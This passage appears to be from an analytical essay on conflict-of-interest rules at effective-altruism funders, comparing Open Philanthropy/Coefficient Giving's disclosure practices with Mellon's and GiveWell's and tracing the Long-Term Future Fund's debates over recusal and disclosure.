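A table from the month of the change gives some idea of how much information readers lost. On 12 August 2017 an outside researcher, riceissa (2017), posted a list of 202 Open Philanthropy grants and marked 26 of them, about one in eight, as having a relationship disclosure. The proportion was higher in AI, where five of the ten listed grants to research groups known for work on AI or its risks had a disclosure. The table doesn't distinguish a casual friendship from an engagement to marry, and it includes only relationships that Open Philanthropy had chosen to publish.

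Removing the old disclosures is harder to justify than no longer publishing new ones. It may have kept some people's past relationships out of web search results, but it also removed public evidence about grants Open Philanthropy had already made, some to organisations it might fund again.

By then Open Philanthropy had already announced, in a post on openness, that it would no longer write in detail about every grant. Two blog posts on why it considered AI risk a good cause had taken one person more than 70 hours and still gave only an outline. General readers sent few helpful criticisms, so it relied mostly on the communities that knew each subject best. Open Philanthropy's *Why we don’t write in detail about every grant* adds that writing very little about a grant can be a good way to save staff time.

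Relying on expert communities makes sense for judging research but works less well for conflicts of interest. In AI safety, the experts are often grantees, applicants or friends of the funder's staff, so they have reasons not to ask awkward questions. An outsider who can't assess a research proposal can still recognize a conflict if the grant investigator lives with the applicant.

### The argument for funding people the staff know

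A year before the change, Karnofsky's essay *Hits-based Giving* (2016) had explained why Open Philanthropy tolerated conflicts. The essay starts from expected value, the amount of good a grant might do multiplied by its chance of success. A $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as a $1 million grant with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. Karnofsky suspected that a few enormous successes, or "hits", account for much of the good philanthropy does. If so, a rule against conflicts that blocks even one hit could lose more good than many failed grants.

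Open Philanthropy looked for specialists with strong connections in their fields, so its programme officers were sometimes friends with the people best suited to be their advisers and grantees. Karnofsky thought strict conflict rules would block some of these people. He and many of the staff also belonged to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He had become friends with people who shared his values and ways of reasoning, and lived with some of them. If he asked his friends not to advise him or apply for money, he would lose some of the opinions he valued most.

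Karnofsky conceded that these situations carry a "greatly elevated risk" of bias. Open Philanthropy aimed to tell decision-makers about relevant connections, look hard for opposing views and get input from staff who had no ties to the applicant. Key staff were to understand the main issues for themselves as far as practical, rather than rely on friends, and to ask how their relationships might be distorting their judgement. Open Philanthropy edited the essay after August 2017 to match its new practice, so the surviving version may not include everything the organisation originally promised about disclosure.

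The essay makes a good case against refusing to fund friends, but a weaker one against recusal. In Karnofsky's example, the friends have to stay away. Under an ordinary recusal rule, an investigator's friend can still apply, and a colleague makes the decision. The funder loses the investigator's judgement but can still ask the investigator for facts. Losing that judgement is serious if nobody else on the staff understands the work, but less so if the team has several specialists.

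Hits-based giving also makes bias harder to detect. Suppose friendship leads an investigator to put a project's chance of success at 10 percent when it is really 5 percent. The grant is then worth half what the investigator thinks, but its failure would not reveal the bias, because most such grants fail anyway. Ten independent grants like this would all fail about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent if each really had a 10 percent chance of success. The funder would need results from many more grants to tell the difference.

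Karnofsky also wanted as few people as possible to make each decision. Ideally, the best-informed staff member would largely determine the grants in a field, and managers would check less as they came to trust that person. In a small field, the best-informed person probably also has the most friends among the applicants.

Coefficient Giving's rewritten version of the essay, *Hits-Based Giving*, leaves out the passage on conflicts. Coefficient Giving may still accept the argument, since its conflict policy continues to describe staff connections as a useful source of information. The funder also still prefers not to require consensus, and gives the example of a grant that took three days from proposal to approval.

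According to the new version, investigators forecast a grant's odds of success and later check how accurate they were. Coefficient could use these forecasts to look for favouritism, by seeing whether investigators overestimate the odds more for grants with a disclosed relationship than for others, but the new version doesn't mention doing so.

### The current procedure

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* is the current public summary of an internal document. It defines a conflict as an actual or perceived one between someone's private interests and their official responsibilities. The policy also covers hiring and purchasing, but people who investigate or recommend grants have extra duties:

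1. The investigator lists relationships and financial interests that might overlap with their grants. These include family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors, people they have mentored and anyone who supports them financially.
2. The investigator updates the list at least once a year, and preferably whenever a new conflict arises.
3. The legal team reviews the list, consults the leadership and sometimes the investigator, and recommends what to do. The mildest measure is to tell the other people who must approve the grant. A stronger one is to have an independent reviewer evaluate it, and the strongest is for the investigator to withdraw from the investigation altogether.
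4. At the start of each investigation or renewal, the investigator makes sure that their manager and the other approvers know about the conflict and any steps it requires.

The choice of measure depends on the intensity of the conflict, the risk of actual or apparent bias, and whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. The last factor is unrelated to the severity of the conflict, so the same close friendship might lead to recusal in a team with five AI specialists but only to internal disclosure in a team with one. This is practical, but it means protection may be weakest where few people have the necessary expertise, and Coefficient has had trouble hiring enough AI grantmakers.

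The procedure also depends on what investigators choose to report, because the legal team can't review a friendship it doesn't know about. To encourage honesty, Coefficient promises never to hold excessive disclosure against anyone, but a failure to disclose may count as a performance issue. Investigators still have to decide who counts as a close friend, which isn't obvious in a field where many people work, live and socialise together.

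*COI policies for grantmakers* (Wise, 2023), part of a project on reforms in effective altruism, suggests a longer list of relationships for funders to consider. The list includes housemates, former partners, competitors, and people the grantmaker has strong feelings about, perhaps after many arguments online. Coefficient's policy can cover these cases because it asks for "any other interests" that could cause a conflict. But an investigator who works through the named categories will mostly think of people they might favour, and could more easily overlook a grudge against an applicant.

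The rules on gifts and payments apply to all staff. Coefficient recommends that they refuse gifts from grantees, applicants and contractors if they can do so politely, and they must disclose any gift they accept that is worth more than $50. They need advance approval for any outside wage, fee or honorarium, even at a market rate. They must tell the legal team about offers of free travel or event tickets, which Coefficient may ask them to decline, and then pay the cost itself.

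Staff may not trade in companies on Coefficient's restricted list, or use important nonpublic information to trade in any company. The investment rules cover individual shares, bets on prediction markets, and impact certificates, which are tradable claims to the credit for a charitable project. They do not cover index funds.

A trading ban leaves existing conflicts in place. Someone who owned shares in an AI company before joining would have to disclose them if the shares might affect their grants, but nothing in the summary requires them to sell. If the company were on the restricted list, the ban could prevent them from selling, unless the internal policy allows exceptions. Coefficient doesn't publish the list, so outsiders don't know whether it includes the frontier AI companies.

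### Changes between the 2025 and 2026 summaries

Open Philanthropy had an earlier version of the summary online in 2025. Much of the text is the same in both, but several passages differ:

| Subject | 2025 summary | 2026 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the legal review | A "material conflicts" list that requires the investigator to take certain steps | The legal team "recommends" measures |
| Updates between yearly reviews | Investigators "should aim to" make them | Investigators "are encouraged to" make them |
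| Gifts from grantees | Refusal is the default | Refusal is the recommended approach |
| Examples of conflicts | Six, including a spouse who is an executive at a grantee | No list of examples |
| Gifts to outsiders | Operations staff approve them, with a stricter rule for government officials | No rule given |
| Seats on nonprofit boards | No section | Coefficient generally discourages them |

The change from "requires" to "recommends" could matter most, because the policy is much weaker if an investigator may ignore the legal team's advice. However, Coefficient Giving still writes of "requiring" an independent review or a recusal, and of the "steps required", so at least some measures seem to be compulsory. It is less clear who makes them compulsory, and who decides if an investigator or a senior manager disagrees with the legal team.

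The new wording is weak evidence that the policy has changed. Someone may have preferred a gentler tone, since the advice on wine and chocolates became softer too. The gift section still mentions the "OP team", so someone seems to have adapted the old text for the new name. Coefficient promises to update the page after material changes to the policy, but it may have made this update for other reasons.

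The same caution applies to the other differences. A spouse's job at a grantee surely still counts as a conflict, because the list of relationships to report still includes family. Coefficient may have discouraged board seats internally for years before saying so publicly.

The safer conclusion is that Coefficient now promises the public less than Open Philanthropy did. In 2025 a critic could ask whether an investigator had taken the compulsory steps listed in the policy, but in 2026 Coefficient could answer that those steps were only recommendations. Coefficient could remove the doubt by publishing the full policy, as critics have asked funders to do, or by adding a dated note explaining each change.

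### Staff on grantees' boards

Open Philanthropy staff sat on grantees' boards before the policy had a section on board seats. After Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, the best-known case was Claire Zabel's. She ran an Open Philanthropy programme that funded effective altruism groups and projects, and she was on the board of the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity that housed several of them. In 2021 she was the grant investigator for a grant of more than £10 million to that charity, mostly to buy Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford.

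Zabel later publicly confirmed both roles. She said that large funders often join the boards of organisations they support, and that she had joined partly because the roles would complement each other, including when she investigated grants to the charity. The leaders of both organisations knew about the arrangement, and the charity did not pay her.

One critic, who had worked in charities for 12 years and submitted at least 200 funding bids, had never come across a funder who did this. He thought nobody should be on both sides of such a large transaction when a colleague could easily have assessed the application, though he didn't accuse Zabel of bad faith. Defenders replied that she had nothing to gain personally and was on the board more or less as the funder's representative. If she had withdrawn from the decision, Open Philanthropy would have lost the inside knowledge that made the seat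 useful. Some of them still thought Open Philanthropy should have announced her two roles when it made the grant.

In a comment on Wise's post, Jeff Kaufman accepted that a funder may deliberately place an employee on a grantee's board. He was more concerned about a fund employee who is already on a charity's board when it applies for a grant. That employee may have chosen the charity out of personal loyalty, and Kaufman thought they should disclose the seat and often recuse themselves.

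However, even a director whom the funder chose has a duty of loyalty to the charity and must act in its interests, which usually include getting the grant. Directors also have a duty of confidentiality, which can prevent them from telling the funder things it would want to know. Coefficient Giving cites these two duties as its reasons for discouraging board service, especially with grantees and potential grantees.

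Coefficient suggests that staff become board observers instead of directors, or give the organisation detailed feedback. Observers normally attend meetings without a vote or a director's legal duties, so the funder keeps access to much of the information but gives up formal control. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a conference venue, but it would have defeated much of the purpose of the OpenAI partnership.

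Coefficient still permits board seats under conditions that it doesn't publish, so outsiders may have to learn about a seat from the other organisation. For example, GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures* (2013, last updated May 2025) lists Open Philanthropy's Norma Altshuler as a member of GiveWell's board.

### Gaps in the published rules

Coefficient Giving's policy applies to all "team members", but the summary doesn't define the term, so it isn't clear whether it includes Tuna and Moskovitz. Their investments could create larger conflicts than any employee's, but an ordinary staff policy is poorly suited to handling them because the legal team would have to tell the organization's main donors what to do.

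Outside advisers are a more practical problem. Open Philanthropy gave strong weight to the opinions of technical advisers on AI. Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs* reproduces the funder's description of a $230,000 grant for interpretability research, which tries to explain how AI models work internally. Open Philanthropy made the grant primarily because an external technical adviser recommended it.

Nothing suggests that this adviser had a conflict. But if an adviser were a friend of an applicant, the investigator's own list of relationships would not show the friendship. Coefficient may question its advisers about conflicts or bind them by contract, though it doesn't mention this in the summary. Wise thought that a policy could usefully cover people funders regularly ask about applicants, even if they have no formal role.

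The rules for people who approve grants are less detailed than those for people who investigate them. Under the 2025 examples, supervising an investigation into a friend's project was clearly a conflict. Under the 2026 summary, a manager would still have to report such a conflict to the legal team, but only people who investigate or recommend grants clearly have to keep a list. Since a typical grant needs only one active approval besides the investigator's, the approver's friendships matter nearly as much as the investigator's.

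Coefficient also doesn't explain what a recused investigator may still do. Withdrawing "altogether" might mean saying nothing about the applicant, or it might allow the investigator to answer a colleague's questions. Wise suggests letting people with conflicts share information and opinions while keeping them out of the final decision. This lets others use what they know, but a respected colleague's strong opinion can influence the decision as much as a vote.

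Coefficient doesn't report how many grants involve a conflict, how many go to an independent reviewer or how often investigators recuse themselves. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether its legal team insists on recusal often or almost never. Annual totals would provide this information without naming anyone.

### How Mellon's rules differ

The Mellon Foundation publishes its whole policy, including the disclosure form, and fills several of these gaps. The policy covers trustees, staff, and paid advisers and consultants who have enough influence over the foundation or its spending. Staff need permission from both the president and the chief legal officer before joining a grantee's board.

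Mellon also keeps better records of how it handles conflicts. When a conflict reaches the board, trustees with no stake in the matter must find that the transaction is fair, reasonable and in the foundation's best interest. The minutes must record that the conflicted person disclosed the interest and stayed out of the deliberation and vote. If a conflict comes to light only after the board has approved a decision, the other trustees must review it. The chief legal officer reports each disclosure and its outcome to the board's audit committee, so the committee can notice if the legal team is too lenient.

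Coefficient is stricter in some other ways. Its investigators must report close friends and mentors, while Mellon's examples don't include friendship. Coefficient also bans its whole team from trading restricted shares. Mellon's personal trading rules are more detailed, requiring written approval for many trades and a 60-day holding period for individual shares, but they cover only its investment staff, its chief legal officer and others who can see confidential investment data.

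Part of the difference is legal. Mellon is a private foundation that follows New York's nonprofit rules, which influence its board procedures. *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* (Karnofsky, 2017) explains that Open Philanthropy chose to become a limited liability company because it wanted more freedom to recommend investments and political giving. The company stopped filing nonprofit tax forms, but the nonprofits that make the grants still file theirs.

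Mellon's policy does not require it to tell the public which grants involved a conflict, so the rules of at least one large conventional foundation would allow Coefficient's decision to keep individual relationships private. The stronger criticism of Coefficient is that it publishes less of its policy than Mellon does and shows no comparable system of records and board oversight. A faster funder might reasonably avoid sending every grant to a committee, but it could still send the committee a list of conflicts afterwards.

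### Whether the donors can do the checking

The main criticism of internal disclosure is that readers have to assume any grant might be biased. When Open Philanthropy published relationships, the absence of a disclosure suggested that the investigator had no important ties to the grantee, but it no longer does. If the proportions in riceissa's table still held, a reader would know only that about one grant in eight involved a relationship, and perhaps half of those in AI. This is unfair to grantees with no connection to the staff, who come under the same suspicion as everyone else.

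Open Philanthropy's defenders can reply that it answers to its donors. Karnofsky wrote that the organization had always aimed to serve a few major philanthropists, whereas GiveWell advises many people who give smaller amounts. Its main donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, also covered Open Philanthropy's operating costs in 2025, and as board members they can ask about any relationship. If they are content for an investigator to recommend a friend's project, it is hard to see why the public should be told about the friendship.

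This is a good answer to the charge that Open Philanthropy misled its donors, but it was more convincing in 2016, when Tuna and Karnofsky both had to sign off on every grant. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* confirms that Good Ventures still has no staff of its own. Two donors can't examine the relationships behind more than $1 billion a year in grants, so they have to rely on the organisation they would be checking.

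Other people now depend on the process too. Coefficient doesn't say in the summary whether its other donors can see conflicts that affect their money. Other AI safety funders ask its staff for advice. A rejected applicant may want to know whether the investigator was close to a competitor, and the public has an interest in grants meant to influence AI policy.

Privacy is a better reason for secrecy than the donors' access, but GiveWell shows that a funder can still publish a lot. It discloses relationships between its staff, board members and advisers and the organisations it funds, and often says who stayed out of a decision. For example, Daniela Amodei is on GiveWell's board, and the heads of two of its grantees are trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. GiveWell says she recuses herself from board decisions about them and their organisations. It also discloses that one employee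 rented a flat from a board member of a grantee.

One of the less flattering entries concerns a $150,000 grant that GiveWell made in 2020 to IDinsight, a research organisation. GiveWell had already hired IDinsight's chief executive, Neil Buddy Shah, as its own managing director, but he had not yet left IDinsight. GiveWell reports that his input shaped the decision, so readers can judge whether that was acceptable.

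GiveWell's approach would be harder to copy in AI safety. Most of its entries concern jobs and board seats, which people seldom mind making public, and it mainly funds established organisations. Coefficient could publish less and still answer much of the criticism. For example, it could state on a grant page that the investigator had a close personal relationship with someone at the organisation and that a colleague made the recommendation. That would protect the person's identity fairly well at an organisation with 50 employees, but readers could probably guess who it was in a new research group of three.

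## The Long-Term Future Fund: fund managers who know the applicants

Many grants from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) went to individuals, so disclosing a manager's relationship with a grantee would reveal who was involved. The fund also raised money from the public, and these donors, unlike Moskovitz and Tuna, had no board seats from which to ask about conflicts privately. In 2020, one of its managers proposed that the fund tell donors about most such relationships and usually still let the manager involved vote. Two years later, the fund's working rule was instead that managers normally stayed out of decisions about people they were close to, and the fund didn't have to tell donors about the relationships.

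### Part-time managers and familiar applicants

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was part of EA Funds, a set of donor funds that began inside the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. In December 2020 the LTFF had five volunteer managers: Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal. They had other work, such as Gleave's PhD and Habryka's job running the online forum LessWrong. They thought their light evaluation process suited small grants, but not an organisation that wanted $500,000 or more every year.

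Habryka (2020) explained in *Request for Feedback* that, for most grants, one fund manager investigated and the others provided basic oversight. Usually only one or two managers knew enough about a project and its people to assess it, and the whole group couldn't spend more than about an hour on any grant.

The managers often knew the applicants. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommended 23 grants worth $923,150, 20 of them to named individuals. Alex Zhu, then a manager, recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers. Each time he gave almost the same reason, that the research was promising and he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with them. Zhu mentioned in the write-up that he had co-founded a software company with one of the three. For another grantee, Habryka drew on start-up advice that it is easier to find a new place for someone who has already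 proved trustworthy and skilled than to find someone completely new.

Strangers could also get money. In the same round, Habryka recommended $28,000 for a project to give maths olympiad medallists copies of a Harry Potter fan novel, although he didn't know the project's leader.

Habryka was more hesitant about a $20,000 grant to Connor Flexman, an independent researcher who lived in the same group house as him. Habryka disclosed this, along with the fact that he was the main person behind the recommendation and had seen no externally verifiable evidence of Flexman's judgement and competence. He also relied on a strong recommendation from John Salvatier, who was already working with Flexman and had asked for money to hire him. Salvatier knew Flexman's work well but had an interest in the grant, which readers could see from the write-up.

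Some people have been both grantees and managers of the fund. Ozzie Gooen received $70,000 in that round to build forecasting software, commented on the fund's draft conflict policy in 2020, and became a guest manager in 2021.

The fund's hiring made such ties more likely. Jonas_ and SamDeere (2021), in *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers*, reported that EA Funds had recruited privately through its own networks, partly because it believed that managers with many contacts in their area do substantially better. They also reported that candidates recommended directly by EA Funds' contacts did better on anonymised work tests than those suggested by other candidates or community members. This is some evidence that the network was good at spotting talent, but the comparison leaves out people whom nobody in the network knew, because they couldn't apply.

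### The 2020 draft policy

Habryka wrote his draft with some CEA staff and the other managers, and posted it for comments on 5 February 2020. He wasn't very attached to the details. He expected a significant fraction of grants to go to people the managers already had a relationship with, so he didn't want many conflicts to block a grant or a vote. In return, the fund would be very open about its conflicts.

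The draft had three tiers of conflicts. Managers had to tell their colleagues about some, the fund had to publish others when it recommended the grant, and the most serious required recusal or prevented the grant. The fund would not generally publish recusals or the reasons for them.

| Manager's tie to the applicant | Must the manager recuse? | Must the manager or fund disclose the tie? |
|---|---|---|
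| Romantic or sexual partner, now or within the past year | Yes | To colleagues |
| Close family | Yes | To colleagues |
| Substantial past relationship that ended over a year ago | No | Publicly, if the manager votes |
| Partner of the manager's partner | No | Publicly, if the manager votes |
| Housemate | No | Publicly, if the manager votes |
| Manager's partner or very close friend works for the applicant or depends on them for money | No | Publicly, if the manager votes |
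| Close friend, at about four hours a month together over the past year | No | Yes, audience not specified |
| Collaborator on a project with $10,000 at stake or over 50 hours of work | No | Yes, audience not specified |
| Ordinary friend | No | No |

A "substantial" past relationship meant roughly more than three dates or two weeks. Even meeting for an hour a week was enough to count as a close friendship. Habryka seems to have intended the fund to publish close friendships too, since he planned to disclose them for a while and then ask donors whether this made any grants look worse.

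Numerical rules are easier to apply, but they can produce odd results. Habryka had lived in houses with 18 or more people and had seen many of his housemates less than he saw casual acquaintances, so he suggested that the housemate rule might apply only to homes with up to about seven people.

A longer, non-binding list described ties that managers were more likely to need to disclose. It included ties to applicants who were short of money or early in their careers, had done the manager a major favour, or had shared an intense experience with them, such as a week-long meditation retreat. It also included past quarrels, political opponents and competing projects. As a general test, managers could ask themselves whether they had strong feelings unrelated to the applicant's work, or would find it unusually hard to turn the person down. The guidance therefore covers grudges, which the categories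 in Coefficient Giving's current policy mostly don't mention.

A commenter called Larks noticed that the draft had no rule for a manager whom the applicant employed or paid. Habryka replied that a broader CEA policy, also still a draft, dealt with this. It defined a manager's "own organisation" as one that:

- currently employed the manager, had done so in the past 12 months or was likely to do so in the foreseeable future;
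- used the manager as a volunteer, board member or similar adviser;
- employed the manager's close relative or intimate partner;
- gave the manager a substantial financial interest.

Managers couldn't propose a grant to their own organisation, advocate for one or take part in the decision. They could still answer colleagues' questions neutrally. They could also argue against the grant, which assumes that people are biased only in favour of organisations they know. Someone who left an employer on bad terms six months earlier might be biased against it.

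The two drafts also differed on what should happen if a manager's partner worked for an organisation that applied. CEA's rule required recusal, while Habryka's required only publication. Habryka meant his policy to supplement CEA's, so the stricter rule would presumably have applied, but a manager who read only his draft could have thought publication was enough.

### Whether recusal removes the only expert

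Several commenters thought the draft was too lax. Will Bradshaw wanted managers to recuse themselves from applications by close friends and active collaborators, and to disclose ordinary friendships. Gooen was surprised that the draft made recusal a last resort, since the managers lived in different places and one could talk to the applicant while another decided. He also thought recusal would make managers' friends worry less about being judged.

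Habryka replied that only one or two managers could assess a typical project, and that they were also the ones most likely to know the applicant. The managers worked part-time, so they couldn't explain everything they knew to one another. If the expert withdrew, he argued, the others could either reject a promising grant or take the expert's word for it. If they took the expert's word, they would be voting mostly out of trust in a conflicted colleague, and the grant would appear to have independent support when it had very little. Habryka thought this would reduce accountability.

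He also worried about the incentives a strict rule would create. A project would be less likely to get funding if it worked closely with a grantmaker, and grantmakers would lose influence by getting to know the projects they found most exciting. He gave the example of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that grew out of projects Open Philanthropy staff had collaborated on. He believed CSET couldn't have started without their help and that they knew the most about it when it applied for money.

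Habryka preferred the fund's existing practice. If a grant's only strong supporters had a possible weak conflict, the managers looked for more references and other outside evidence, but usually still took those supporters' votes into account. They could also veto a grant that seemed to result from the relationship.

Larks objected that a recused manager whose opinion decided the outcome wasn't really recused. A US Supreme Court justice who withdraws from a case takes no part in the debate or the vote. Larks wanted the other managers to research the application and make the decision, which would also reduce any unfair advantage for people inside the community.

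An anonymous commenter doubted that people in general could judge a housemate, close friend or former partner reasonably objectively, especially if the applicant was desperate for money. Ben Pace disagreed, pointing out that chief executives often decide whether to promote or dismiss colleagues who are close friends, and that many do it well. But if a chief executive keeps a friend who performs poorly in an important job, the company's results can soon show it. Fund managers seldom get such quick feedback on a research grant.

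As a compromise, the anonymous commenter suggested that recused managers give their colleagues an analysis and a recommendation, and that the colleagues vote anonymously. Jonas Vollmer, then an adviser to the fund, made a similar case in May 2020. He thought recusal had very little downside, because the recused manager could still provide information and the others could still approve the grant. They would also have to investigate it more thoroughly, which Habryka had said he wanted. Vollmer considered a veto less reliable because it depended on busy colleagues noticing a problem.

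Habryka replied that in practice recused people stopped arguing for a grant, and their colleagues didn't ask them for what they knew. He said an organisation whose staff could talk for hundreds of hours might get that information, but a loose committee would not.

His argument explains why recusal is a burden for a part-time fund, but managers without a conflict were already recommending work they couldn't fully judge. In the April 2019 round, Habryka supported a $30,000 grant for Alex Turner's research on limiting the side effects of AI systems, although he doubted that this line of work would make much progress on the main alignment problems. He wouldn't have recommended it, or at least not as much money, without the endorsement of other researchers he trusted. When a colleague had a conflict, the other managers could have relied on an outside expert in the same way, if they could find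 one who wasn't close to the applicant. Finding one would have taken time, as did the extra references Habryka wanted for conflicted grants.

The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) made two $75,000 grants that year, one to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Gleave was a graduate student, and one to AI Impacts, where Bergal worked as a contractor. Each recused themselves from the discussion and vote on the grant to their own organisation, and the fund published the reasons. Habryka wrote the assessment of the first grant and Gleave the second. Habryka's was openly sceptical, and he saw about a 20 percent chance that he would change his mind about how much good similar grants would do.

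So the fund could recuse a well-informed manager and still make the grant. However, the other managers already knew the work of these established organisations, whereas only one manager might be able to assess an unknown researcher. Outsiders also couldn't see any promising grants that the fund lost through recusal, because the LTFF didn't publish rejections. Researchers have compared expertise and bias directly in medical grant review, but the LTFF published no comparable data.

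### What publication could cost applicants

Another anonymous commenter opposed ever publishing past romantic or sexual relationships. The commenter said people might not apply for fear of having their private lives on the internet, or might agree to publication because they needed the money and regret it later. HowieL, a donor to the fund, agreed, especially when a relationship of two weeks could count.

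The draft did protect the privacy of the closest relationships. A manager who was dating an applicant had to withdraw, and the fund would then keep the relationship private. If they had dated two years earlier, the manager could vote, but the fund would then have to publish the past relationship. Donors have more need to know about a tie when the person who has it helped make the decision, although the rule seems backwards from the applicant's point of view.

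Michael St. Jules suggested letting applicants ask for a particular manager's recusal, either at the start or after seeing the proposed disclosure, so that the fund would have nothing to publish. Habryka thought the natural time to object was when the fund showed successful applicants its final write-up. They could then ask for changes, or for a new vote without that manager. That would work well for an applicant with several potential supporters on the fund, but if the manager was the only expert, the applicant might have to give up their best chance of a grant to keep the relationship private.

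Commenters also argued about the level of detail. rmoehn thought that references to drug use, sexual relationships and "metamours" (the partners of one's partner) would put off conservative donors. HowieL added that a precise definition of close friendship would make it awkward to disclose nothing, because a manager who did so would in effect be telling a friend that they weren't close. He suggested a short official policy with a separate post of examples.

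Habryka was open to two documents but didn't want vague rules. More than half of the most concrete cases he had seen of conflicts of interest leading to abuses of power had come from romantic relationships, and the institutions' general policies had done almost nothing about them. This is one person's experience, and he couldn't discuss most of the cases in public. It is still a reason to name romantic relationships explicitly, though it is less clear that donors needed to read about meditation retreats.

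Larks thought the LTFF had a stronger duty to disclose than Open Philanthropy because the LTFF's donors depended on what it published, just as a company that sells shares to the public has to publish more than a private one. Habryka agreed about disclosure. He wanted the LTFF to copy Open Philanthropy's reluctance to recuse people but not its secrecy.

Even so, his draft gave no information about rejected applications. If a manager argued against a rival's application, donors would never hear of it. Habryka regretted that this left many decisions without accountability, but he didn't know what to do about it. St. Jules proposed sending rejected applicants a short explanation, including any conflicts, that they could publish. That would protect their privacy but mean more writing for managers who were already short of time.

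### Letting someone outside the decision rule on conflicts

Hamish Hobbs proposed that managers tell someone not involved in the grant about any tie that a reasonable person might think had influenced them. They could report it to another fund manager, a CEA employee or a small board. That person or board would choose between recusal, publication, an extra opinion and no action, and would keep a private record in case anyone later raised concerns. The Australian Public Service uses a similar system, including for grants. Hobbs thought one exchange of emails would often be enough.

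He was as concerned with public trust as with good decisions, and suggested asking whether customers in an average pub would find the process legitimate or fishy. Managers who decide for themselves whether to vote on their housemates' applications would probably do badly on that test, however honest they are.

Habryka had suggested a small external board but came to doubt the idea. He had seen dysfunctional organisations set up one board after another until nobody felt responsible for anything, and he expected board members to have even less time than the managers. HowieL thought that a few unbiased people could prevent very bad decisions without spending much time on each case. He also thought nonprofits need such checks more than companies do, because markets don't hold nonprofits accountable.

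Hobbs's proposal avoids part of the problem with expertise, because the outsider has to understand the relationship but not the research. But it doesn't provide a replacement if the outsider decides that an expert must withdraw. Coefficient Giving's legal team now has a similar role, but Coefficient Giving has full-time staff, while the LTFF's managers were volunteers.

### The 2022 beta policy

In a 2020 survey, some donors asked how the Long-Term Future Fund dealt with conflicts of interest. The fund responded that EA Funds was developing a policy and intended to have stricter rules for grants to managers' acquaintances. By then Vollmer, who had argued with Habryka in favour of recusal, was head of EA Funds.

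EA Funds did not publish the policy until early 2022. In March 2021 Jonas_ and SamDeere mentioned that the people who appointed the new managers had recused themselves from some decisions under "our conflict of interest policy". Ofer, the commenter who later questioned Karnofsky about his work on safety standards, asked whether that policy was public. Vollmer said he hoped to publish it within weeks. Ofer asked again the following January, and three days later Vollmer posted what he called the current beta version, explaining that EA Funds had too few staff to finish a polished one soon.

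The version of the conflict-of-interest policy that EA Funds shared aimed to avoid actual or perceived conflicts while making sure that relevant information still reached the people deciding. It covered any relationship that could significantly bias a manager's judgement or appear to do so, including romantic relationships, close friendships, close working relationships and shared homes. Managers had to report conflicts to the fund's chair, and the chair had to report to the executive director of EA Funds. They didn't have to specify the kind of relationship.

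By default, a conflicted manager would not discuss the grant or vote on it. They would also give up access to the evaluation document, so that colleagues could write frankly about the applicant. If the applicant was the manager's partner or best friend, the other managers would vote in that document instead of the usual shared database. The conflicted manager could still answer questions and volunteer an opinion, as an outside referee would.

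This is close to what Vollmer proposed in 2020, and Larks might still have called it weak recusal. But it addresses a problem the earlier debate mostly overlooked, which is that people may hesitate to criticise an applicant if a colleague who lives with that applicant will read the criticism.

The policy made an exception when recusal would leave the fund unable to evaluate a grant. EA Funds would then consider sending the application to another good grantmaker. If that was difficult, it preferred an evaluation by someone with a conflict to no evaluation or a much worse one. Before allowing this, the chair and executive director had to discuss the case carefully and consider extra precautions. Habryka had said that often only one manager had the skills to investigate a grant in a reasonable time. If that was still true in 2022, the exception could have applied to many of the technical AI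 grants for which the policy mattered most.

Managers could publish conflicts or recusals but didn't have to. The mildest penalty for breaking the policy was advice to be more careful, and the most severe was removal from the fund and return of the grant money.

EA Funds does not appear to have published a final version of the policy. An undated EA Funds help page about a related fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, refers to an "EA Funds Conflict of Interest policy" and mentions that managers closely associated with an applicant must not advocate for the grant, but it doesn't include the policy itself. Donors who wanted to read the rules had to find Vollmer's reply in a comment thread.

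### The same applicant under both policies

Suppose a researcher applies for $40,000 to study a technical problem in AI safety, and shares a small flat with the only LTFF manager who understands the subject. EA Funds gave a nearly identical example in the beta policy.

Under Habryka's draft, the manager tells the other managers about the shared flat but can still investigate the application and vote. If nobody else strongly supports the grant, the fund usually looks for outside references and considers the manager's vote with some caution. If the grant goes ahead, the fund discloses publicly that the manager and the researcher live together. The researcher sees the write-up before publication and can ask for a vote without the housemate, but the remaining managers may not feel able to support the project.

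Under the beta policy, the manager reports a conflict to the chair, without having to mention the flat, and withdraws. The other managers can ask for the housemate's opinion but must decide for themselves. If they can't, the chair tries to find another funder. In EA Funds' example, the other possible grantmakers are too busy or have poor judgement. The chair then discusses the case with others, perhaps including the executive director or the trustees, and may approve the grant anyway. Donors might never learn of the conflict.

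Either way, the fund can end up paying the researcher mainly because the housemate thinks the project is good. Under the draft, donors could see this and stop giving if they objected, but the manager needed no special permission to take part. Under the beta policy, senior people had to agree that an exception was justified, but donors had to trust them.

The beta policy is better at preventing a bad grant, because someone without the conflict has to look for an alternative first, but the draft is better for donors who want to check the fund's judgement. EA Funds could have combined them by publishing a short note whenever it used the exception, explaining, for example, that a manager with a close personal tie had evaluated the grant because no other expert was available. The applicant's friends could probably guess who the manager was, but strangers would learn little about the applicant's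 private life.

Publishing even that much became harder as the fund reported less about its grants. In *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) counted 25 grantees over 11 months who had asked the fund not to name them publicly. Their grants totaled $790,251. Another 13 grantees, whose grants totaled $529,819, asked for no public report at all. There are good reasons to allow these requests, but donors can't check for a relationship between a fund manager and an unnamed grantee.

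### Managers who also worked at Open Philanthropy

Managers could also have conflicts of interest from working for two funders. Asya Bergal joined the LTFF in June 2020, became its chair in February 2021 and started at Open Philanthropy that April. Max Daniel joined the EA Infrastructure Fund in March 2021, became its chair a few months later and joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022. Both stayed on as chair after joining Open Philanthropy.

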